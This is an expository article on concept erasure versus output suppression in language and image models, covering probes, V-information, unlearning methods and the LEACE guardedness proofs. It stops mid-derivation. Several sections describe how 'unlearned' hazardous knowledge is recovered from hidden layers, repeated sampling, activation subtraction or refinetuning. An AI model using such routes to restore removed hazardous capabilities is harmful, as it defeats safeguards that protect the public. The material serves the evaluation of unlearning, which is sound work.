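# Removing a Concept from a Model's Representations or Only from Its Outputs: Guarantees and Limits

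## Concepts, representations and the places where a concept can be removed

Concept erasure refers to techniques for removing a chosen property from a machine-learning model or from the vectors it computes. The property may be a person's gender, a grammatical category, an artist's style or a body of hazardous knowledge. An organisation that screens job applications may not want gender to affect its software's rankings, and the owner of an image generator may want it to stop imitating a living painter. Researchers also remove concepts to test how much a model's predictions depend on them.

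"Concept removal" can refer to two different aims. Output suppression changes a model so that it stops expressing the concept, but places no condition on what its internal vectors contain. Representation-level erasure edits those vectors so that a stated class of readers cannot predict the concept from them. A reader is any person or program that makes predictions from the model's numbers or text. A model can pass a test of one aim and fail a test of the other.

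### The path from a prompt to a word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and gpt-oss has 201,088, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). In *Compared to What?* (2026), two small language models learned an invented birth city for each of 108 fictional people. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in the city of", and the correct continuation is one of twelve cities, each a single token. Suppose the correct city for one of these people is Oslo.

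The model first replaces each token with a vector from a lookup table, the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block takes a weighted mixture of information from a position and earlier ones and adds it to that position's vector. A feed-forward block then adds a nonlinear function of that vector alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running total as a residual stream because both blocks add to the vector rather than replace it.

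The representation X is this vector for a given input at a given layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a 32-layer model in which X consists of 4,096 numbers. Across the seven models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), X ranges from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. The last position in the prompt is usually of most interest, because it is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt and the next token depends on its final vector.

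After the last layer, a linear map turns X into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

s = WX + b

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token = i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The program running the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and starts again. If the training worked, "Oslo" has a much higher score than the other eleven cities.

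### Four places to intervene

The earliest place to remove a concept is the training data. A developer can leave out every sentence about the person's birthplace and train from scratch. This is usually too expensive for a large model, so developers turn to unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Filtering the data also works better for some concepts than for others. A fictional person's birth city reaches the model only through training. Gender often appears in the prompt, as a pronoun or a first name, and a model can carry it into X however carefully the developer filtered the training text.

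The next place to intervene is the weights, the numbers that training sets. Most unlearning methods adjust them by fine-tuning, and it matters which weights are adjusted. In one arm of the experiment, *Compared to What?* applies an unlearning method only to block k and the blocks above it, and freezes everything below. For any given prompt, the residual stream after block k−1 is therefore unchanged. The model may stop answering "Oslo", but the lower blocks still encode whatever they did before about the city.

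A third possibility is to edit the vector without changing the weights. An eraser r is a function that replaces X with an erased representation r(X). But attention blocks in later layers also draw on earlier positions, so an eraser that acts on one position at one layer may leave usable copies of the concept elsewhere.

The last place where a concept can be removed is the output. An operator can filter the generated text, or change the model so that its final scores no longer depend on the concept. The second option need not change X much. Suppose that moving X in some direction adds the same constant c to every score. Each exponential in the softmax is then multiplied by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probabilities don't change. Information along such a direction has no effect on the next token but remains fully present in the vector. Reisizadeh, Ruan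 and colleagues (2026) base their formal separation of output suppression from erasure on this fact in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*.

### Concepts, task labels and erasers

Measuring whether a concept has been removed requires labels for it. A concept, written Z, is therefore a variable that takes one of a finite number of values for each input, such as female or male, noun or verb, or one of twelve cities. The labelling procedure determines what Z covers. If annotators marked gender by pronouns alone, then erasing Z means erasing what pronouns indicate, and the claim does not cover subtler cues that the labels do not track. Hazardous knowledge is harder to define this way. Reisizadeh and colleagues let the variable stand for the meaning of the correct response, such as the answer to a biology question, which differs from prompt to prompt.

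After the concept is removed, the representation should still predict a second label, the task label Y. In a collection of short biographies, Z might be the person's gender and Y the profession. Some papers use Z for the erased vector or Y for the concept. From here on, X is always the representation, Z the concept, Y the task label and r the eraser.

An eraser has to meet two conflicting requirements. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, look for a function r such that the vectors r(X) do not predict the concept Z but preserve as much as possible of what X contained. Without the second requirement, r could return the same vector for every input, which would remove Z perfectly along with everything else. In the formulation of *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), r also takes only X as input, not Z, so it can be used on new inputs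 whose true label nobody has recorded.

### Probes

The standard way to test whether X contains Z is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from representations. The researcher runs many labelled inputs through the large model, collects X at some layer, fits the probe on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. Leakage is how much better a reader predicts the concept after removal than the best constant guess does.

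*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains why a probe's accuracy needs careful interpretation. An accuracy of 87.8 per cent means little without a baseline, such as the score of a constant guess or of the same probe on a network with random weights, which can be surprisingly high. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples. One check is to train the probe on a control task with shuffled labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract that score from its score on the real task. Linear probes tend to show a large difference and nonlinear probes a small one. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it does not show whether the large model uses it.

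A probe fitted before the edit may fail afterwards only because the signal has moved, so testing erasure requires a probe trained from scratch on r(X). *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) includes this retraining in the erasure procedure. It removes the signal that the current probe relies on and retrains the probe on the edited vectors at regular intervals, since a new probe can detect information that the old one missed.

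### Mutual information and V-information

A probe's failure is always the failure of one probe. Mutual information is the measure that does not depend on any. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing anything; for twelve equally common cities it is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that has seen X. The difference is the mutual information:

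I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

It is zero exactly when X and Z are statistically independent, in which case no reader of any kind can predict Z better than a constant guess. Independence is the strongest condition one can place on r(X).

It is often stronger than the situation calls for, and hard to verify. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, and yet an analyst without the key learns almost nothing. Their remedy is to fix a family V of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers, and to ask what the best member of that family can do. Writing f(z|X) for the probability that a predictor f gives to the value z, they define

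H_V(Z|X) = the smallest expected value of −log f(Z|X) over all f in V

and H_V(Z) in the same way for predictors that see no input. The V-information is then

I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

The family V must allow its predictors to ignore X, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, it is usually a lower bound on mutual information. This is because no predictor's expected loss can fall below H(Z|X), so H_V(Z|X) is at least H(Z|X). If V includes the constant predictor that outputs the true label frequencies, H_V(Z) equals H(Z). Subtracting gives I_V(X→Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

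Zero V-information therefore leaves open how much a reader outside V could extract. But V-information can be estimated from samples. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that, for typical families of limited complexity, shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples. Estimates of mutual information, by contrast, are notoriously unreliable for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

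Processing X can increase its V-information about Z, but never its mutual information with Z. For example, an ordinary reader can learn nothing from an encrypted text but a great deal once it is decrypted. The layers of a neural network also process their input, so a linear classifier may fail to find a concept at layer 10 while another linear classifier easily finds it at layer 15.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines an eraser r as guarding X against Z, for a family V of predictors and a tolerance ε, if I_V(r(X)→Z), the information about Z that predictors in V can extract from r(X), is below ε. Under the strict definition, no predictor in V does better than a constant guess. Linear guardedness is the case where V consists of all linear predictors.

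### What a guarantee has to specify

The claim "this model no longer encodes gender" is too incomplete to check. A complete version might be that no linear classifier trained on r(X) from layer 20, computed for English-language biographies, predicts gender better than always guessing the majority label. This version specifies the type of classifier and the set of inputs, and it implies that the classifier has access to the edited vectors but not to the originals.

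The choice of reader changes the result even among strong probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests three kinds of probe on the same erased vectors. On one dataset, where always guessing the more common label gives 50.1 per cent accuracy, a four-layer neural network reached 52.9 per cent and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3. Measured as accuracy above that baseline, the network found less than half the leakage that the nearest-neighbour classifier did. The model's own final map is also a reader, and it amplifies some directions more than others. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) finds that part of speech accounts for a larger share of the measured structure after that map than before it.

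Every quantity above is an average over some distribution of inputs, so a poor choice of inputs can make it badly misleading. Each fictional person's name has one city, so for a fixed list of names, any X that distinguishes the names has the full 3.58 bits of mutual information with Z, even if the model never learned a single birthplace. A better test fits the probe on some people and scores it on others, where a model without the facts should give chance accuracy, one in twelve. Even then, the result covers only inputs like those in the sample.

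Security researchers classify adversaries by their access to the model. Black-box adversaries can only send queries, white-box adversaries have the weights and internal vectors, and gray-box adversaries have something in between, such as knowledge of the architecture or the unlearning method. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that an unlearning method's guarantee is only as strong as the class of adversary it was tested against. Four readers cover most of the cases that matter for concept removal.

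| Reader | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A user who only sends prompts | Generated text | Reword the request, or run an automated search over wordings |
| A recipient of stored embeddings | r(X) for a fixed collection of inputs | Train any probe for which it has labelled examples |
| A holder of the weights | The whole model | Compute X for any input and layer, reverse edits, fine-tune |
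| The model's own later layers | r(X), and the vectors at earlier positions | Apply one fixed nonlinear function |

A mathematical guarantee applies most cleanly when the recipient gets only embeddings. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes a data distributor that passes representations to customers and wants to protect the gender or race of the people behind the data. The customers never see the original data X and can't recover it by prompting or fine-tuning, so the protection depends only on what the representation r(X) contains.

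By contrast, if the eraser is a separate step in the program, a reader who holds the weights can remove it by deleting one line. A guarantee about r(X) then does not limit what this reader can learn.

Whether an erased concept still affects the model's behaviour depends on the later layers. *LEACE* ("least-squares concept erasure", 2023) states that if no predictor in a class V can predict the concept Z better than a constant guess, the model cannot use Z either, provided that V is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear classifiers are much less expressive than a stack of nonlinear layers, so the paper applies its eraser at every layer in turn, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing.

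### Two literatures with one name

The term "concept erasure" is used for two bodies of work that have little else in common. The older one is about editing vectors. It goes back to efforts in 2016 to remove gender from word embeddings, and its results are typically theorems or probe accuracies that describe what classifiers cannot recover from r(X).

The other concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from a random image step by step, guided by a vector computed from the prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) fine-tunes the weights of such a model so that it no longer renders a named style or object, and has people judge the resulting pictures for five modern artists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to train the model to treat "Van Gogh" as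 it treats "Artist". Success is also measured on the model's outputs. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) runs image classifiers on the generated pictures and scores how closely each picture matches the concept's name.

By the definitions given earlier, most of this second literature is about output suppression, and its terminology sometimes reflects this. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a 2025 survey of "concept erasure techniques", has "Concept Suppression" in its subtitle. The 2023 paper claimed more for its method, arguing that a change to the weights is permanent and that even a user who has the weights cannot circumvent it, unlike a filter applied when the model runs. That argument is sound for a user who would simply switch a filter off, but it does not address one who trains the model again.

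The two fields have since become less distinct. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, distinguish three levels at which researchers test image models: the pictures produced for a fixed set of prompts, attacks that search for a prompt or text vector that brings back the concept, and audits of the internal representations. These audits bypass the text by inserting a partly noised image of the concept midway through the denoising process and checking whether the network completes the picture. Even this differs from probing, which measures what a separate classifier can predict rather than what the model can still draw.

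## Suppressing a concept in a model's outputs

A concept is suppressed in a model's outputs if few or none of the model's replies to a given set of prompts express it. Whether this holds depends on the prompts, how replies are sampled and the test for whether a reply expresses the concept. In the strictest version, the next token T is statistically independent of the concept Z, so the token gives no information about Z (I(Z;T) = 0). Even then, the representation X can encode the concept fully, as a small example shows.

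### A coordinate that never reaches the output

Take the vector X that enters the final linear map, and let its first coordinate x₁ hold the number of a person's birth city, from 0 to 11. Suppose the map's weight on x₁ is 3 for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token i is then

s_i = 3x₁ + u_i

where u_i is the contribution of all the other coordinates and the constant b. Since 3x₁ is the same for every token, it cancels in the softmax, and the probabilities depend only on the u_i. With three tokens and u = (2, 1, 0), city 0 produces the scores 2, 1 and 0, and city 11 produces 35, 34 and 33. The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in both cases. A probe, meanwhile, can read the city exactly, and a linear probe is enough: give city k the score kx₁ − k²/2, which is highest at k = x₁. If the cities are equally common and the other coordinates contain nothing about them, the token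 carries 0 bits about the city and X carries the full 3.58.

Adding such a coordinate to a model doesn't change its output probabilities on any prompt, so testing generated text can't show that the coordinate is absent. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove a similar result for image classifiers. A network can produce the same outputs on every image in the dataset as a network retrained without the forgotten data, and still have a different distribution of representations.

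### The separation theorem

An exactly silent direction is unlikely in a trained language model. The final map of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32,000 rows, one per token, and only 4,096 columns, so a direction that moves all 32,000 scores by the same amount would be a coincidence. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore work with an approximate version. They call a unit vector v ε-insensitive if some constant λ satisfies

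|(Wv)_i − λ| ≤ ε for every token i

In the example, v is the first coordinate axis, λ is 3 and ε is 0.

Their key lemma bounds how much the token distribution changes when X moves a distance δ along v. The move changes every score by a shared amount, λδ, which cancels in the softmax, plus a remainder of size at most εδ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are, is therefore at most ½ε²δ². The divergence is the second-order remainder of the function log Σ_j exp(s_j). The second derivative of that function along the path is the variance of the score changes under the token probabilities, which is at most (εδ)², and integrating gives the factor of one half. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10, the bound is 0.005 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

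For the theorem itself, they split the representation into

X = x₀ + (μ_Z + ζ)v + ξ

Here x₀ is the overall mean, μ_Z is the average position along v of inputs with concept value Z, ζ is the remaining deviation along v, and ξ is everything perpendicular to v. Let C be the context, meaning the prompt and any text generated so far. The theorem assumes that ζ and ξ are jointly independent of C and Z, and that ζ is Gaussian with variance τ². It concludes that

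I(Z;X) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_Z)/τ²)

I(Z;T|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_Z)

N(μ_Z) is the entropy power of μ_Z, which is the variance of a Gaussian with the same entropy. If N(μ_Z) is 15 times the noise variance, the hidden state holds at least 2 bits about the concept. The lower bound depends on the layers that compute X, while ε depends only on the final map. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that output leakage can be zero while X retains an arbitrarily large amount of information about the concept.

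### Whether the premises fit together

The paper also defines X as a deterministic function of the context C, which conflicts with the Gaussian noise. If C determines X, it also determines the position of X along v, and subtracting μ_Z leaves ζ as a function of C and Z. ζ can then be independent of C and Z only if it is constant. Since ζ has mean zero, that constant is zero, so τ = 0 and there is no Gaussian noise to use in the formula.

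Adding real noise to the hidden state would not be enough for the theorem to apply, because ξ must also be independent of the context. If it were, X would contain no information about the prompt except the concept. If ε were also zero, the model would produce the same next-token distribution for every prompt.

Each bound has a further problem. The lower bound requires μ_Z to vary continuously. For a concept with finitely many labels, such as twelve cities, μ_Z takes at most twelve values, so its entropy power is zero and the bound reduces to I(Z;X) ≥ 0. The upper bound limits a quantity that is zero for every model of this kind, because once the context is fixed, the model draws the token from a fixed distribution, and knowing the true city doesn't help predict the draw. This holds even for a model that always answers "Oslo" correctly.

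The conclusion still holds in a simpler form. Let X = a(Z)v + q, where a assigns a different number to each concept value, and q is perpendicular to v and independent of Z but can vary with the prompt. The position of X along v identifies the concept value, so I(Z;X) = H(Z). Applying the lemma to pairs of concept values and averaging gives I(Z;T) ≤ ε² Var(a(Z)), with no need for noise. The small example is the case ε = 0, which proves that a model can suppress a concept completely in its outputs and still encode it completely. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models do this.

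### How unlearning changes a language model

Most of the evidence comes from unlearning experiments, which divide the data into a forget set to remove and a retain set to preserve. Gradient difference, the simplest method, trains the model to do worse on the forget set while still doing well on the retain set. Because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit, training can keep increasing it in ways that damage the whole model.

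Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is gentler because it pushes less against an answer as that answer becomes less likely. If p is the probability that the model now gives to an answer it should forget and p₀ is the probability it gave originally, NPO minimises (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a positive constant. The SimNPO variant does not use the original model as a reference. All of these methods train on token probabilities, and X changes only as a by-product.

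Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains on X directly. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced an early version called CUT. At a chosen layer, CUT moves the representation of hazardous text in a "novice" direction. This direction is the difference between the representations of two prompts, one describing the model as a novice in the subject and the other as an expert. A second loss term keeps X close to its original value on ordinary text. RMU replaces the novice direction with a random one.

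The benchmark consists of four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. CUT reduced the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. Linear probes at every layer also did little better than chance, which the paper took as evidence that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

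### Reading answers from intermediate layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues study the same question with a probe that generates text. For each layer, they copy the unlearned model's final linear map, attach the copy to X at that layer and train it while keeping the model frozen. They use 80 per cent of the forget set to train the probe to predict each token of the correct answer from the representation of the question and the answer so far. They then have the probe generate answers to the questions in the remaining 20 per cent.

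| Benchmark | Material | Model | Unlearning methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions about 20 invented authors | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the reply implies the true answer |
| MUSE-News | 100 news articles and 100 questions on BBC news | Llama-2-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Overlap with the true wording |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biology, rewritten as open questions | Zephyr-7B | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | A language model's grade from 1 to 4 |

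SURE and SAM are variants designed to withstand later changes to the weights. On TOFU, almost every method produced a model that leaked more from its hidden layers than from its output. On MUSE-News, NPO, SURE and SAM cut the model's score for reproducing articles from 56.3 to between 0.0 and 0.3, but probes at several layers still recovered substantial stretches of the articles. On one test question, about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party, the NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model answered 2000, but probes at layer 28 of both models produced the correct answer, 2005.

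These results have two weaknesses. The probe is large, with about 131 million weights for Llama 2, and in TOFU it may learn things about an author from the training questions that help with the held-out ones. The probe results are compared with the original model, which cannot show how much of the score comes from the probe's own learning. Measuring that requires a comparison with a model that never saw the material, which a later section covers.

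The other weakness is in the explanation. Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the leakage mainly to a final map that has become insensitive to the sensitive directions. If so, sampling more replies would not help a user recover the suppressed information, yet they found that it does. On the MUSE-News questions, the most revealing of 64 sampled answers scored 96.4 on average for the original model, 90.9 after NPO and 83.3 after SAM. The correct answers had become less likely, but the models could still produce them.

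*TULIP* (2026) takes a hidden state from a model that has learned the forget set (the facts to be unlearned) and inserts it into the same layer of a model that never learned those facts. The second model then answers correctly for the entire set. This shows that an intermediate state can already contain the answer, and that a model needs only general ability to turn it into a word. Unlearning that changes only the later layers would leave such a state intact.

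Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, find this pattern in models trained to answer "I don't know" about a few of TOFU's invented authors. The hidden states stayed close to the original model's through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones. To reverse the change, they unlearned a different group of authors and recorded the average shift this caused in X at each layer. Subtracting that shift while the first model ran restored about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 per cent in Gemma2-9B. These figures are upper bounds, because they tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forgotten questions. Subtracting random directions had much less effect. The shift contained none of the forgotten facts because it came from other authors, so the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned model itself.

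### Why a multiple-choice probe found nothing

RMU appeared to cause the most forgetting on WMDP's original multiple-choice questions, scoring 31.2 per cent, compared with 41.6 for SimNPO and 42.5 for NPO. But it was substantially more vulnerable than either to the text-writing probe.

The two probes give different results because they predict different things. Both are linear maps from X to scores, so nonlinearity does not explain the difference. The older probe chooses among A, B, C and D from a single vector. The letter is an arbitrary label for the correct option's position, so the probe succeeds only if the model has compared the four options and encoded the position of the best one in the same way for every question. RMU can disrupt that comparison without removing the knowledge it draws on. The older probe tested a concept Z whose four values are the letters, and its failure is only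 weak evidence about a Z that stands for the content of the answer.

The text-writing probe also gets a training signal from every token of the answer, and its initial weights already translate hidden states into words. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues also removed the answer options from the questions, and RMU may respond differently to the changed format. Running both probes on the same prompts would show how much of the gap is due to the probe.

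### Training a model against the probe

The remedy that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose is probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). It adds a third term to the usual training objective:

minimise L_forget + αL_retain − (β/m) L_probe

L_forget is the NPO loss, and L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. L_probe is the total loss of the best text-writing probes at m chosen layers. Subtracting it rewards the model for making even those probes fail. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the three losses.

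On TOFU, 26.7% of the original model's replies implied the true answer, compared with 18.6% after NPO and 13.0% after PARS, with no loss on the retained authors. After PARS, the layer-28 probe produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" for the question about the stag party, but layer 28 is one of the four layers PARS trained against in that model.

The paper's summary overstates the gains. It reports perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the score in the results table is 13.0 rather than zero. It also reports an 82.7 per cent reduction in leakage over 64 samples, but the table shows a fall from 84.3 to 73.7, or about 13 per cent. Finally, it reports that PARS reduced the reproduction of articles after renewed fine-tuning by 61 per cent relative to SAM. The table gives 41.3 for SAM and 26.8 for PARS, a reduction of 35 per cent.

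PARS added about two hours to NPO runs that otherwise took one to two hours. With four probed layers, it also needed an estimated 15 per cent more GPU memory on MUSE-News and 50 per cent more on TOFU. The method comes with no guarantee. It makes X hard to read for one kind of probe at a few layers, but another kind may still be able to read it.

### Image classifiers that lose a class

The mechanism is easier to see in image classifiers, because the concept is one of the classes and accuracy measures it directly. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) starts from neural collapse, a regularity of fully trained classifiers in which the representations of all images in class k gather around their mean m_k, and the final layer's weight vector for that class points in the same direction as m_k.

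Gao and colleagues prove that when gradient ascent unlearns class k while the means stay fixed, the weight vector for that class becomes −(1 − γ)m_k for some γ between 0 and 1. This vector points in the opposite direction to the class mean, so the network never chooses class k for images of that class, even though X has not changed. They then tested output suppression in a trained network by freezing the earlier layers and running the existing unlearning methods on the final layer alone. Accuracy on one forgotten class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fell to zero or almost zero, while accuracy on the other nine stayed above 93 per cent.

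Even when the same methods could change the whole network, most of the forgotten class remained in X. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a new linear probe trained on the last layer's input.

| Network | Output, other classes | Output, forgotten class | Linear probe, forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 93.98 | 94.02 |
| Random labels | 92.93 | 0.00 | 92.49 |
| SalUn | 93.19 | 0.00 | 92.57 |
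| SCRUB | 91.37 | 0.00 | 74.79 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 | 0.00 | 67.09 |
| Retrained without the class | 94.74 | 0.00 | 77.35 |

In the last row, the network never saw the class, yet a probe still recognises it 77 per cent of the time, because features learned from other images also distinguish this class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe scored higher on the retrained network (85.2 per cent) than on the original (75.0 per cent). A high probe score therefore does not prove that a network retains information from training on a class. Measured by probe score, SCRUB and NegGrad+ left less information about the class than retraining did.

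Gao and colleagues also tried fixing each class's final weights at the mean of its representations, so that the final layer could not change independently of them. Combined with an unlearning method called UNSIR, this reduced probe accuracy to 31 per cent on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, with 92 per cent on the others. The model's output now recognised the forgotten class 13 per cent of the time, so fixing the weights weakened the output suppression somewhat but changed the representations more deeply.

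Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, try to restore a class while the network runs. They use a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses X as a long list of features of which only a few are active at once, and find the features that mark the class. For each one, they replace the unlearned network's value h with

h + 10(h_orig − h)

where h_orig is the original network's value for the same image. Across twelve unlearning methods on a vision transformer, this often restored the class almost entirely. With random-label training, for example, accuracy on CIFAR-10's bird class rose from 0 to 100 per cent at each of the three layers tested.

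But the restored information need not come from the unlearned network. The formula amounts to 10h_orig − 9h, so even if unlearning had set every h to zero, the later layers would receive the original features at ten times their strength. In TULIP's grafting experiment, a model that had not learned a fact could produce it from another model's hidden state. A network retrained without birds, starting from a general pretrained model, also returned to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent under this test. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features that survive from pretraining, but inserting the original network's features may explain it equally well.

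Only EU-K, which resets and retrains the last K layers, stayed at 0 per cent throughout. Jang and colleagues count this result as deletion, but it could equally mean that the new layers no longer convert bird features into the label. The test measures whether the later layers can still use a representation of the class. Gao and colleagues' probe gives more direct evidence of what the unlearned network contains.

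### When controlling the output is enough

Someone who uses a closed service through a website or programming interface (API) cannot probe the model's layers. From this user's point of view, the contents of X concern only the operator, who can also use tools other than training. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) assumes that the adversary sees only the current model's replies and that the host may also screen queries and filter answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) considers a milder case, in which non-adversarial users mention a forgotten topic by accident. Yong and colleagues also accept that output tests remain useful when outsiders can only send queries.

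Shankar and colleagues rate output suppression as sufficient against word-for-word copying of copyrighted text and casual extraction attempts, but not against systematic search. For hazardous knowledge, they require the model to be equivalent to one retrained without that knowledge, which no method in their survey reliably achieves.

Removal cannot replace output control either, because a model can produce information that was not in its training data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model trained without a particular telephone number can still generate it from general patterns in telephone numbers. A model retrained without one person's records may infer that person's health from data about similar people and details in the prompt. But suppression probably won't satisfy a law that requires the removal of particular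 training data.

The argument for controlling only outputs assumes that the weights stay private and that the operator controls fine-tuning. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that its method does not stop anyone with an open model from teaching it the hazardous material again. Many services also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. According to *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), relearning is harder through an API, particularly if the provider restricts fine-tuning or monitors queries.

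How well suppression works also depends on what the service returns. *Position* (2024), which argues that unlearning papers should state their threat model, distinguishes an API that returns only a reply from one that returns the score of every token. In the example with the twelve cities, the probabilities reveal nothing about the city, but the raw scores 2, 1, 0 and 35, 34, 33 identify it. *Position* also considers whether the adversary can still reach earlier versions of the model. An adversary who can reach one can get the answer from it without breaking the suppression.

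Suppression must also hold for every prompt and sample that users can try, not just the prompts in a benchmark. The results for 64 samples show that current methods fall far short of this, and automated prompt search, covered in a later section, makes it even harder to achieve. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) therefore advises anyone with only API access to claim suppression in deployment, and to claim removal from the model only with evidence from attempts to recover the concept.

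Finally, the argument assumes that the harm comes from the model's wording. A screening program may rank applicants by gender even if its replies never mention gender. Testing the replies for gendered words would miss this. The operator would have to test whether the rankings depend on gender, or remove gender from the representations that produce them.

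## Linear guardedness and the closed-form eraser LEACE

To remove gender from the representations behind a ranking, an operator needs a precise condition for when it is gone and an edit that meets this condition without destroying the other information in the vectors. For linear readers, a concept is gone if and only if X has the same average for every value of the concept. An affine edit multiplies X by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and the smallest such edit that meets this condition has an explicit formula. *LEACE*, which shares its name with the eraser, proves both results.

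### The definition

A predictor η takes X and returns one score for each value of the concept. A loss L(η(X), Z) measures how badly those scores fit the true value. The benchmark is the best a reader can do without looking at X:

L_τ = the smallest expected value of L(b, Z) over all constant score vectors b

The paper calls L_τ the trivially attainable loss. If the loss is −log of the probability given to the true label, and the concept has two equally common values, the best constant prediction gives each value a probability of one half, so L_τ is log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

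X guards Z against a family V of predictors, under a class of losses, if no predictor in V has an expected loss below L_τ for any loss in the class. The formal definition requires X to be among the worst possible random vectors for predicting Z. The two definitions are equivalent because every predictor is constant on a vector that is always zero, which makes that vector the worst possible. If the class contains only the log loss, guardedness means that X has zero V-information about Z.

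In linear guardedness, V contains every predictor η(x) = Ax + b, for any matrix A and vector b. The class of losses contains every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of two score vectors never exceeds the average of their losses. This includes the log loss of logistic regression, squared error, and the hinge loss of support vector machines, but not the error rate, which is the fraction of wrong answers.

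### Four equivalent conditions

Let μ be the overall mean of X, and let Z_k be 1 when the concept has value k and 0 otherwise. If X has a finite mean and every concept value has positive probability, the following conditions are equivalent:

1. For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant.
2. The class means are equal: E[X | Z = k] = μ for every k.
3. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every Z_k.
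4. Every linear predictor has the same average score for every concept value.

The paper calls the last condition statistical parity. In discussions of fairness, that term usually means that a system makes favourable decisions at the same rate for each group. Here it means only that the groups have equal average scores, and groups with equal averages can still exceed a threshold at different rates.

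The second condition is the easiest to check, since it requires only one average per concept value. To see that it implies the first, take any linear predictor η(x) = Ax + b and any convex loss L, and split the expected loss by concept value:

E[L(η(X), Z)] = Σ_k P(Z = k) · E[L(η(X), k) | Z = k]

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Within each class, therefore,

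E[L(η(X), k) | Z = k] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = k], k)

Because η is linear, its average score in class k is its score at the class mean:

E[η(X) | Z = k] = A·E[X | Z = k] + b

If the class means are equal, the right-hand side is Aμ + b for every k. Putting the steps together gives

E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ Σ_k P(Z = k) · L(Aμ + b, k) ≥ L_τ

The middle expression is the expected loss of a predictor that always returns Aμ + b, so it is at least L_τ. The proof uses convexity in the second step and linearity in the third, and the guarantee fails for readers that lack either.

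For the converse, it is enough to consider the log loss. The best constant predictor has scores b_k = log P(Z = k), which the softmax turns into the true label frequencies p_k. Now let the predictor begin to use X, and differentiate the expected loss with respect to the weights for value k, starting from zero. The derivative is

E[(p_k − Z_k)X] = p_k μ − E[Z_k X] = −Cov(X, Z_k)

If this covariance is not zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, and the predictor beats the constant. Guardedness therefore forces every covariance to be zero. Since

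Cov(X, Z_k) = P(Z = k) · (E[X | Z = k] − μ)

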